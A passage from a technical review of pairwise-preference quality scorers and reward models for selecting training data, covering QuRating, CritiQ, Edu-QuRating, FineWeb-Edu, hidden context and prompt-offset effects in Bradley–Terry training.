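On pairs of texts held back from training, QuRater's scores agreed with the judge's ranking 93.5% to 95.1% of the time, depending on the criterion. The same network trained from random weights reached only 85% to 88%, so some of QuRater's accuracy comes from the pretrained language model it was built on.

These figures leave out the pairs that failed the confidence filter, which for writing style were 28% of the total. If QuRater did no better than chance on those, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 82%. The remaining pairs are also easier to judge than the ones a reward model compares. Two random documents may be a spam page and a textbook chapter, while two responses to one prompt often come from the same language model and resemble each other. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model therefore doesn't show that it learned less well than QuRater.

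More importantly, the accuracy measures agreement with GPT-3.5-turbo, which supplied the preferences in QuRating. Wettig and colleagues only spot-checked those preferences against their own. For each criterion, they picked 40 texts they considered strong and 40 they considered weak, which gives 1,600 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo's preferences matched theirs on 91.9% of pairs for facts and trivia and on 97.6% to 98.5% for the other criteria. But they chose clear-cut texts. The good writing included Shakespeare and famous speeches, and the bad writing included spam. For educational value, they compared Khan Academy explanations with transcripts of reality television. A model can pass this test without being able to tell which of two ordinary articles teaches more, and selecting web data requires many such choices. Wettig and colleagues call for large-scale collection of human judgements.

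### Why they used pairs

Wettig and colleagues chose pairwise judgements partly because of their test of writing style on ten texts, where pairwise judgements scored 0.79 and single grades scored 0.61. Ten texts form 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, 0.79 means about 40 pairs were in the right order and 0.61 means about 36, a difference of roughly four pairs.

The test covered one criterion and one judge, and the correct ranking was the team's own opinion. They ranked an excerpt from an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel first, the abstract of a gene-editing paper second, and a string of random characters last. The team ran each method three times and reports standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.06, but these measure only the randomness in the judge's answers, and another ten texts might have given a larger gap or none. The result agrees with the older research on human assessors, which gives a better reason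 to expect an advantage from comparing pairs. Wettig and colleagues also expect the gap to vary between language models and between prompts.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, choose the format to suit the data. Their judge, a 30-billion-parameter language model, normally grades documents one at a time. In small, heavily curated datasets, most documents get nearly the same grade, so the team has the judge compare documents in pairs instead. Each document takes part in seven comparisons, and the team fits a Bradley–Terry score to each one without training a scorer. This works for a small dataset but can't score documents outside it. A scorer such as QuRater is needed when a corpus has far too many documents to compare.

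### Deriving the criteria from people's choices

QuRating's criteria came from the researchers' own ideas about good text. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CritiQ*, derived theirs from a few dozen human choices, separately for code, mathematics and logic:

1. Expert annotators compare 25 to 30 pairs of texts from the domain and choose the better one in each.
2. The system takes its first criteria from a list of 342 that the team extracted from papers about datasets. If too few suit the domain, GPT-4o writes more.
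3. An open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares every pair on each criterion, or abstains if the criterion doesn't apply.
4. The system keeps the criteria that match the experts' choices well and discards those that match badly. GPT-4o examines the mistakes made under the others and rewrites them. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
5. Qwen labels 25,000 new pairs by majority vote over the final criteria, and a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters trains on them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and hard labels.

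Thirty pairs is a small sample for choosing among so many criteria. Coin flips would match at least 20 of 30 choices about 5% of the time, so a long list is likely to contain some useless criteria that match well by chance. Guo and colleagues therefore tested the system on new pairs, using only pairs on which three annotators had agreed.

| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Qwen asked which text is better, with no criterion | 76.0% |
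| Qwen with QuRating's writing-style question | 61.9% |
| Qwen with QuRating's educational-value question | 79.4% |
| Qwen voting over CritiQ's criteria | 87.3% |
| CritiQ's trained scorer | 90.0% |

Judgments based on QuRating's question about facts and trivia agreed with the annotators on only 44% of the mathematics pairs, which is no better than guessing. A proof can be excellent without any trivia, so the low agreement reflects how much the right criterion depends on the kind of text, not a flaw in the question. CritiQ had an advantage in this comparison because its criteria were fitted to choices made under the same guidelines as the test.

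The trained scorer agreed with people more often than the votes it learned from did. This is plausible, because training on many labels can average out a judge's random errors, but the evidence is weak. The scorer's largest lead, on the mathematics test, was about four pairs out of 70.

Guo and colleagues then used the scores to choose data for further training of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Training on the selected data gave higher average results than training on a random sample of the same size: 53.9% versus 44.2% on code, 26.0% versus 22.2% on mathematics and 34.4% versus 30.1% on logic. The random samples for mathematics and logic left the model slightly worse than before, so the selected data improved on the original model by only 3.3 and 1.7 points in those areas. We also can't tell from this comparison whether selecting data with QuRating's scores would have worked equally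 well.

### Splitting educational value into parts

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a corpus in which every page had already passed a filter for educational content. A page that passes such a filter can still be engaging but wrong, or accurate but impossible for a beginner to follow. The main scorer gives six ratings: the level of knowledge required, suitability for primary school, suitability for secondary school, factual accuracy, engagement, and pedagogical structure (whether the material comes in a clear order, with examples that fit). Two other scorers rate 14 aspects of teaching children to read.

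QuRating needed 20 answers per pair because the probabilities behind GPT-3.5-turbo's choices weren't available. Garrod and colleagues used the probabilities that their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave to the answers "A" and "B" as the soft label. In a trial on 500 samples, these labels differed from those produced by repeated sampling by less than 0.03 on average and took a twentieth of the requests.

On 50,000 new pairs per criterion, the scorer matched the judge 89.5% of the time with QuRating's base model and 91.7% with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. These figures aren't directly comparable with QuRating's, which cover different texts and criteria and only confident judgements. Increasing the training pairs from 20,000 to 200,000 reduced the loss on new pairs from 0.307 to 0.245, but doubling them to 400,000 reduced it only to 0.244. Part of the remaining loss comes from the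 judge's own uncertainty, which no scorer can remove.

As an outside check, the team scored about 15,800 teaching materials labeled by education level. The ratings for required knowledge and for primary-school suitability had the strongest correlations with those labels, 0.62 and 0.64. This supports the ratings of level, but the team chose data using the other three ratings (accuracy, engagement and structure), which the labels can't confirm.

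For that experiment, the scorer rated 322 million documents, which took about 2,300 GPU hours. The team kept the 16% that were above the median on accuracy, engagement and structure. It then trained language models with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each, varying only the web text, which made up 70% of the data. The team also tested a second selection, produced by an error in the thresholds, that was stricter on structure and looser on accuracy and engagement.

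| Web text | Mean accuracy on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (baseline) | 38.1% |
| Above the median on all three ratings | 39.0% |
| Stricter on structure | 39.6% |
| Half stricter on structure, half general web text | 39.6% |

All three selections beat the baseline, mostly through gains of three to five points on ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Results on MMLU (academic subjects) barely changed. The team's budget allowed only one training run per mixture, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The accidental selection beat the intended one by 0.6 points, which is more than half of the intended selection's lead over the baseline. The selected pages also came from a version of FineWeb-Edu with more duplicates removed, which may account for part of the gain. Garrod and colleagues also tried the scores as rewards for a model that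 answers teachers' requests, where every text does have a prompt.

### Scorers trained on single grades

FineWeb-Edu, the baseline in that experiment, was itself built with a quality scorer, but that scorer was trained without comparisons. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt listed criteria and had the model add up points, which worked better than asking for a single overall grade. It also focused the grading on primary and middle-school knowledge, so that highly technical pages would not get the best grades.

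The team used an existing embedding model, a network that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to process each page. They left that network unchanged and fitted a linear regression from the numbers to the grades. FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages with a rounded score of 3 or more, which contain 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. On 50,000 pages outside the training set, the scorer had an F1 score of 82% at this threshold. F1 combines the share of selected pages that qualify with the share of qualifying pages that are selected. A page qualifies if Llama 3 graded it 3 or higher, so this scorer also imitates a language model.

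Like QuRater, the FineWeb-Edu scorer receives only the text. Because it predicts grades, a fixed threshold makes sense, whereas Garrod and colleagues had to set their cut-offs by percentile. The FineWeb-Edu scorer also takes less compute to run, processing about 2.5 billion tokens per hour on an H100, a common Nvidia chip, compared with about 0.5 billion for QuRater. However, QuRater gives four ratings, and its labels can separate two pages that would both have received a 3 on FineWeb-Edu's scale.

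The simple scorer worked well. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for the same model trained on unselected FineWeb pages. The Edu-QuRating experiment can't show whether labeling pairs would have worked better, because it changed the judge, the criteria and the size of the scorer as well as the label format.

### What current pipelines use

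Published pipelines still rely mostly on scorers trained without comparisons. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) repeats the FineWeb-Edu recipe for German. It has Llama-3.3-70B grade 500,000 documents and uses separate scorers for coherence, information value and educational quality. *From Data to Device* (2026) uses a similar German scorer to filter data for a language model that runs on phones. NVIDIA's data-curation software also includes such scorers.

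The other common choice is the classifier from DataComp-LM (DCLM), which needs neither grades nor pairs. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains, it learns to tell good examples from random web pages. The good examples are synthetic instructions with answers, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A page scores highly if it resembles them. The scorer doesn't receive a user's request as a separate input, but its standard of quality comes largely from texts that answer one. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to other languages.

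Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, point out that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each discard about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for very long training runs. They therefore combine several classifiers and have a language model rephrase some of the text. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) checked its judge more carefully than QuRating did, by first collecting human ratings of educational value and using them to choose which language model should do the grading.

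Scorers trained on pairwise preferences also remain in use. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) lists two of them, QuRating and PairQual, alongside FineWeb-Edu's scorer among tools for rating single examples. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that all of these scorers are independent of the model being trained, so the text they rate highly may not be what that model needs.

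### The same design for speech

The method works for any medium in which people can compare two items. Researchers usually measure the quality of recorded speech by averaging listeners' grades, which vary with the listener and the test procedure. *PrefSQA* (Fan and Williamson, 2026) trains a network on pairs of recordings instead. The network gives each recording a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty, σ². It divides the difference between two scores by √(σ²_A + σ²_B), within fixed limits, and applies the usual logistic function, so an uncertain pair gets a prediction closer to 50%. The loss is the usual cross-entropy. On artificial pairs, where the better recording is the one with less background noise, the network was right 96.3% of the time when both recordings contained the same sentence and 90.4% when the sentences differed. On choices by real listeners, it reached 84.3% on one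 dataset, where an older method reached 86.3%, and 68.2% on another, where a different older method reached 70.4%.

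## What a scorer loses and gains when the input is left out

A quality scorer must give a text the same score for every request it might answer. Suppose texts A and B could each answer two requests. People prefer A 90% of the time under the first request, which makes up 60% of cases, and 20% of the time under the second, which makes up the other 40%. A reward model can fit both rates by scoring A 2.20 points above B for the first request and 1.39 points below B for the second. A quality scorer must fit all the comparisons with a single difference, Δ = s(A) − s(B).

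### Averaging over unseen requests

The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so averaging the loss over requests gives the same result as averaging the labels first. Let ω̄ be the probability that people prefer A, averaged over the requests that occur with this pair. This average acts as a soft label, and the loss is lowest when the score difference Δ satisfies σ(Δ) = ω̄. Here ω̄ = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the best Δ is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49. The scorer therefore ranks A first for both requests, although 80% of people prefer B under the second. Its choice matches a randomly chosen person's 62% of the time. A reward model that picked A for the first request and B for the second would match 86% of the time.

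The ranking also depends on the mix of requests. If the first request's share falls below 43%, ω̄ drops below 0.5 and the scorer ranks B first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever collects the comparisons therefore influences the ranking by choosing which requests to include.

More data can't remove the extra loss caused by leaving out the request. Without the request, the lowest possible loss on this pair is the entropy of a 62–38 split, 0.66. With the request, it is the average of the entropies of a 90–10 split and a 20–80 split, weighted 60 to 40, which is 0.40. The difference before rounding is 0.27 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. This is the mutual information between the request and the label, or how much knowing the request reduces uncertainty about the label. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats.

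With more than two texts, there may be no set of scores that fits all the preferences averaged over requests, even if the preferences under each request follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Training then finds the closest fit, as in the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of average over prompts to define a reward model's prompt-free preference, because a model that receives the prompt can still neglect it.

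### Counting votes instead of benefits

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the scorer's input. A missing request is one example. Others are who the annotator is, which standard they apply, and random errors of judgement. Ordinary reward models have hidden context too, since they rarely receive facts about the user.

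Hidden context can make training favour the less beneficial text. Suppose 60% of users gain 2 units more from text A than from text B, and 40% gain 5 units more from B than from A. On average, B is better by 0.8 units. If each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with benefits as the scores, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group picks it 0.7% of the time. Overall, users pick A 53% of the time, so training ranks A first. Raising the second group's gain from 5 units to 50 would hardly change that percentage, because that group already picks B almost every time.

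Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an alternative to the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a scorer that can give any alternative any score. In their model, each person always picks the alternative with the greater benefit, so the averaged preference in the example would be 0.60.

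The result follows from the loss, because at its minimum each text's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the text that wins more often must have the higher score.

With two texts, the Borda count gives the same order as a majority vote, but adding a third text can change the Borda order. Suppose 60% of people rank three texts A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A wins only 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 70% because everyone prefers it to C. Training therefore puts B first. A quality scorer's ranking of two pages can thus depend on what else is in the corpus. The assumption that pairs are random fits QuRater better than it fits most reward models, although QuRater's confidence filter removes the closest comparisons.

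The Borda ranking agrees with average benefit in some cases, for example, roughly, when hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every alternative. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Regression on each person's benefit would recover it, but people would have to report their benefits on a common scale, and grading tends to fail at that step.

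The same problem arises when the scorer has the request but no information about the user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college. Averaging benefits across users also has risks, because it gives more weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

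The team tested the effect on real data with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that compares pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the standard used for each pair. The team then measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training.

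| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people judged similar responses by different standards. Scoring each response by the lowest 1% of its range reduced the jailbreak rate to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another, with helpfulness accuracy at about 66%. Without this cautious rule, the two versions had jailbreak rates of 30.5% and 32.1%, both higher than the standard model's. The improvement therefore came from the rule, which doesn't identify which standard applies to a new request.

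### Giving the scorer more context

A more direct remedy is to add the missing information to the input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., NeurIPS 2024) introduces a dataset to measure how much this helps. Each item has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, each favouring a different response. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A context that calls for nutritional facts and history favours one essay, and a context about the economics of the food industry favours the other. The prompt alone gives no reason to prefer either, so a scorer without the context can't do better than chance on average.

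The context was either a short criterion or a longer scenario describing why the user was asking. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the data. In samples of 100 items of each type, people agreed with its labels on 97% of those with criteria and 95% of those with scenarios. The team tested an open 7-billion-parameter reward model, then fine-tuned it on about 34,000 examples, most of them from the new dataset.

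| Test set | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Fine-tuned model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed preferences, criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversed preferences, scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | 89.4% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |

The first two rows are an extreme case, because the team designed the pairs to be impossible to judge without context. Most pairs in Preference Bench have a clear winner even without context, and adding it raised accuracy by only about two points. The Chatbot Arena row uses choices that people made in real conversations, with contexts that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and responses. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 85.9% for the original model and 90.9% for the fine-tuned one,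 but a context written with that knowledge can give away the answer.

The team also tested whether one description of a user could serve for many prompts. They wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test set as each user would. The fine-tuned model matched those labels 52.8% of the time without a profile and 80.3% of the time with one. For one user, the match rate rose from 31.3% to 81.5%, so the model's default preferences had been mostly the opposite of that user's. GPT-4 Turbo could also infer a profile from a user's choices. Profiles inferred from two choices raised the average match rate to 63.7%, and profiles inferred from 32 raised it to 76.2%. These users were invented and a language model made their choices, so real people may be harder to predict.

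Pitis and colleagues show that the error in a predicted score difference is at most the sum of two parts: the error that would remain with the right context, and the error from guessing the context wrongly. Annotators might therefore help more by recording what a user needs than by judging more pairs of responses to a vague prompt. Context also helps only if the model uses it. When the team added an instruction to favour bad responses, the original model still preferred the normally better response in 64.8% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and the fine-tuned model did so in 51.8%. Every model in these experiments received the prompt, so the 51% scores measure only the loss from withholding further context.

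### One free constant for every prompt

Quality scorers also have an advantage from how their training pairs are formed. A reward model's loss doesn't determine the prompt offset c(x), so training on 30,000 prompts leaves 30,000 free constants.

Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses. The table shows what happens when only the second prompt's offset changes.

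| Response | No offset | Offset of +2 on prompt 2 | Offset of −1 on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better response | 2.0 (kept) | 2.0 | 2.0 (kept) |
| Prompt 1, worse response | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 (kept) |
| Prompt 2, better response | 1.5 (kept) | 3.5 (kept) | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, worse response | 0.5 | 2.5 (kept) | −0.5 |

The scores within each prompt always differ by 1 point, so in all three cases the model gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31 per pair. The comparisons can't show which selection is right, because nobody compared a response to prompt 1 with a response to prompt 2.

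An offset makes no difference when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, and it cancels out when the developer compares two language models on the same prompts. It can change the result when someone keeps the top fraction of a pool or accepts everything above a fixed score.

A quality scorer trained on random pairs of documents, by contrast, has only one free constant, which is added to every document's score. If the scorer raised the scores of legal pages alone by 2 points, its predictions would change for every pair of a legal page and a recipe, and so would the loss.

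Each of QuRater's training documents appears in only one pair, so no chain of comparisons links them all. If every document had its own freely adjustable score, scores from different pairs would not be comparable. QuRater avoids this problem because one network computes all the scores from features that many documents share. How well those features link the documents depends on the connectivity of the training pairs, a measure that Pukdee and colleagues introduced.

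The shared scale comes from pairing texts across the corpus and doesn't require leaving out the input. A developer could keep the prompts and ask annotators which of two responses serves its own prompt better. This would put responses to different prompts on one scale, but an annotator might have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about fever. A quality scorer's judge has an easier task because it applies one criterion to both texts. A quality scorer trained only on pairs about the same topic could still have an arbitrary offset for each topic, so its scores might not be comparable across topics.

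### Comparing scores across prompts

The loss permits arbitrary offsets, but trained reward models don't necessarily have them. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the prompt alone predicts the average reward a language model will earn on it. They took 4,000 prompts on coding, maths, instruction following and general chat, and sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models. They scored the responses with three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, then fitted a linear regression to predict the average reward from an embedding of the prompt.

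For one of the reward models, the regression explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average reward on prompts held back from training, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Some of this reflects differences between the four categories. Within single categories, the figure ranged from 19% to 50%. Random offsets would add variation that no regression could predict.

Offsets can be predictable and still be wrong. For example, a reward model that gave lower scores to every response to a long prompt would have predictable averages that don't reflect quality. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward, allowing for cost, and this worked better than choosing by category. But this routing compares language models on the same prompt, where the offset cancels, so its success doesn't show that scores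 are comparable between prompts.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared scores across prompts directly. They trained a reward model without pairs, on 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations. A language model classified the user's next message on a scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the reward model learned to predict the class. Because the classes mean the same thing for every prompt, they also determine the offset.

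The team tested the models on 948 further responses, each labelled as well or badly received. They measured how often each model scored a well-received response above a badly received one, even when the two came from different conversations. Their model did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs, but the test favoured it because the labels came from the same source as its training data and were produced in nearly the same way. On RewardBench, where both responses answer the same prompt, the larger version of their model scored 86.0%, while several models trained on pairs scored above 90%.

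A scorer can also be better at comparing prompts than at choosing between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-graded response to each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given.

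The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation was between prompts (74% for GPT-5's grades and 81% for the reference scores). GPT-5 could recognise that all the responses to one prompt were worse than those to another, but this doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. It also used only about 20 different grades, so two-thirds of the comparisons ended in ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. A single measure of agreement can therefore hide a failure either within prompts or between them.

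### Selecting responses from a pool

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) separately measures how well a scorer selects good responses from a pool covering many prompts and how well it compares responses to the same prompt. For the first, it keeps a fixed share of the pool with the highest scores and averages independent quality ratings of those responses. For the second, it reports how often the scorer picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

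Their main experiment varied how much a reward model learned about the average quality of each prompt's responses. It used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Regression on the ratings of one prompt's responses has a loss with two parts:

average of (r − h)² = spread of the errors around their mean + (mean r − mean h)²

Here r is the reward and h is the human rating. Adding the same offset to every reward for a prompt changes only the second part of the loss. The team trained otherwise identical models with three versions of the loss: one with the correct mean ratings, one with mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and one without the second part. The last version, like the Bradley–Terry loss, does not constrain the offset.

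Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 5,239 prompts with four responses each, and every run was repeated with five random seeds. The models were then tested on 1,123 other prompts with 4,492 responses in total, of which the top 30% were kept.

| Loss | Mean rating kept, 1.7B | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Mean rating kept, 0.6B | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
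| Correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled means | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| No mean term | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the model without the mean term was the most accurate within prompts but selected a worse set than the model with the correct means. The difference was 0.118 points for the larger model, with a confidence interval from 0.072 to 0.160, and 0.095 for the smaller one. The model with the correct means selected the better set with every seed. Random selection would give 2.850, so the larger model lost about a quarter of its improvement over chance when the mean term was left out. A developer who chose between these models by their accuracy within prompts would pick the worse one for filtering data.

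The team repeated the experiment with models trained on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested on HelpSteer. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct means again gave the best selection, at 3.222, compared with 3.144 with shuffled means and 3.162 without a mean term. This time, the model with the correct means was also the most accurate within prompts, at 68.1%.

A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs scored 66.8% within prompts and selected a set rated 3.042. It was 0.016 points behind the model trained with correct means when choosing the best of four responses to one prompt, a difference that could be chance, but 0.180 points behind when selecting from the whole pool. This suggests that its offsets were poorly placed. But the free offset can't be the whole explanation, because the model without a mean term also had one and still selected a set rated 0.120 points higher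 than the Bradley–Terry model's. Another difference is that the regression models used the ratings themselves, while the Bradley–Terry model learned only which response won.

### Subtracting the prompt's mean score

If offsets were arbitrary, removing them should improve selection. *Removing prompt-template bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025) applies this idea during training by learning an offset and subtracting it before optimising the policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested subtraction for selecting responses, using six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, two small language models wrote 12 reference responses. The researchers subtracted the references' mean score from the scores of the prompt's four rated responses, which preserves the ranking within each prompt. They then selected the top 454 of the 1,512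 rated responses.

| Reward model | Training data | Change in mean rating | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of responses added | Mean rating of responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | −0.333 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | −0.264 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | −0.148 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | −0.150 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
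| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | −0.128 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | −0.066 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Before subtraction, the six scorers' selections had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for perfect selection. Subtraction lowered all six means, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because it moved places in the selection from prompts with good responses to prompts with poor ones. The third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost between 29 and 102 of the 454 places.

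The loss appeared at every retention rate tested, from 10% to 70%. On a test of whether responses followed explicit instructions, subtraction lowered the pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered the estimated quality of the selection for five of the six models, though one of those declines could be chance. Peng and colleagues' model lost 0.165 points on HelpSteer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which graded the responses directly, lost 0.098 and 0.215.

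The references' mean score reflects both an offset and how well the two small models answered the prompt. If an easy prompt leads to good answers from every model, subtracting the mean removes a real difference in quality. The choice of model also matters, since six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, caused a smaller loss than six from either of the others. The experiment shows that subtracting the mean discards useful information, but can't separate the offset from the quality of the responses.

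### Why free offsets can still be informative

Informative offsets are unsurprising in the three models trained on ratings, since their loss penalises a wrong mean. The three models trained on pairs had no such penalty, yet two of them lost more from subtraction than any of the others. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine their offsets, but that doesn't make the offsets random. Many sets of weights predict equally well within prompts, and training arrives at one of them.

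Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons why the scores might share a common scale across prompts, and they call both speculation. The first is that reward models start from pretrained language models and learn from many prompts with only a few responses each, so using one scale may be the easiest way to generalise to new prompts. The second is that some kinds of response, such as refusals, may lose comparisons under almost any prompt. If the network learns to lower the score whenever it detects a refusal, four refusals to the same prompt will all score low, even though nobody compared them with responses to other prompts.

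Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements offer some support for a common scale that depends on the prompt. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between a model's mean score and the mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58. When the team replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the differences in mean score between prompts therefore seems to come from reading each response together with its prompt, which a quality scorer can't do. The generic instruction may also have been an unfamiliar kind of input, which could itself have lowered the correlation.

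The offsets also contain errors. On HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly varied between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. In one check on its single-turn prompts, all 17 released reward models and open judges scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A fixed threshold is therefore unreliable across datasets. For five of the six models, thresholds that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

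Correcting the scores by fitting separate weights to the reference mean and to a response's difference from it didn't clearly improve on the raw scores. There is also no evidence yet that better selection leads to a better language model. A test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model showed no difference between fine-tuning on data selected with raw scores and fine-tuning on data selected after subtraction. The judges often changed their answer when the order of the responses changed, so the test could have missed a real difference.

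*Poolwise* also didn't test a quality scorer trained on random pairs. The argument that such a scorer's shared scale helps with selection is based on the scorer's loss function, and the scale helps only if the scorer measures the right quality.

### When the request can be left out

A quality scorer loses nothing by leaving out the request if people's preference between two texts is the same under every request. The mutual information between preference and request, given the two texts, is then zero, and the scorer can fit the comparisons as well as a reward model can. Many decisions in filtering web data nearly meet this condition, such as choosing between a readable article and a page of repeated keywords.

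QuRater's training labels don't depend on a user request, because its judge was, by design, not given one. A scorer trained on RLHF comparisons with the prompts deleted would lose information that affected the labels, because the annotators chose each response in light of a prompt. QuRater has a similar problem only when someone uses its scores to judge answers to particular requests.

A scorer that doesn't see the request can still rank two responses correctly when preferences vary between requests. If people prefer response A 90% of the time under one request and 60% under another, the average preference for A is above 50% however often each request occurs. The scorer therefore correctly picks A in both cases, although its probabilities are wrong. Leaving out the request does more damage when preferences reverse from one request to another. Users may ask for one sentence or a full explanation,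 for French or English, or for code in a particular language, and no single ranking of the responses suits all of these requests.

Responses sometimes reveal the prompt. If two responses both list the causes of the First World War, the prompt almost certainly asked for them, and a scorer can judge the responses accordingly. In data where most responses reveal their prompts this way, deleting the prompts would raise the loss very little. But a scorer that doesn't see the prompt would give a high score to an excellent list of the First World War's causes even when the question was about the Second World War.

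Even a fixed criterion can leave out some context. A judge asked which text is more educational has to assume a reader, because a clear lesson for a ten-year-old teaches a physicist nothing. Edu-QuRating partly addresses this with separate ratings for primary and secondary school, so whoever selects the data can choose the reader by choosing a rating, without giving the scorer a prompt. This works for a few broad groups of readers, but a chatbot's users make far too many different requests for each to have its own rating.

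## Reward models that receive the prompt but make little use of it

A reward model receives the prompt, but nothing in its training forces it to use the prompt when choosing between two responses. If it scores responses without using the prompt, it works like a quality scorer that never receives one, and it gives high scores to good text that answers the wrong question.

### Why the loss allows it

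In the earlier example with two texts and two requests, leaving out the request raised the loss because the same two texts appeared under both requests, with opposite majorities. Preference datasets rarely contain such cases. As Mao and colleagues point out, there are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt.

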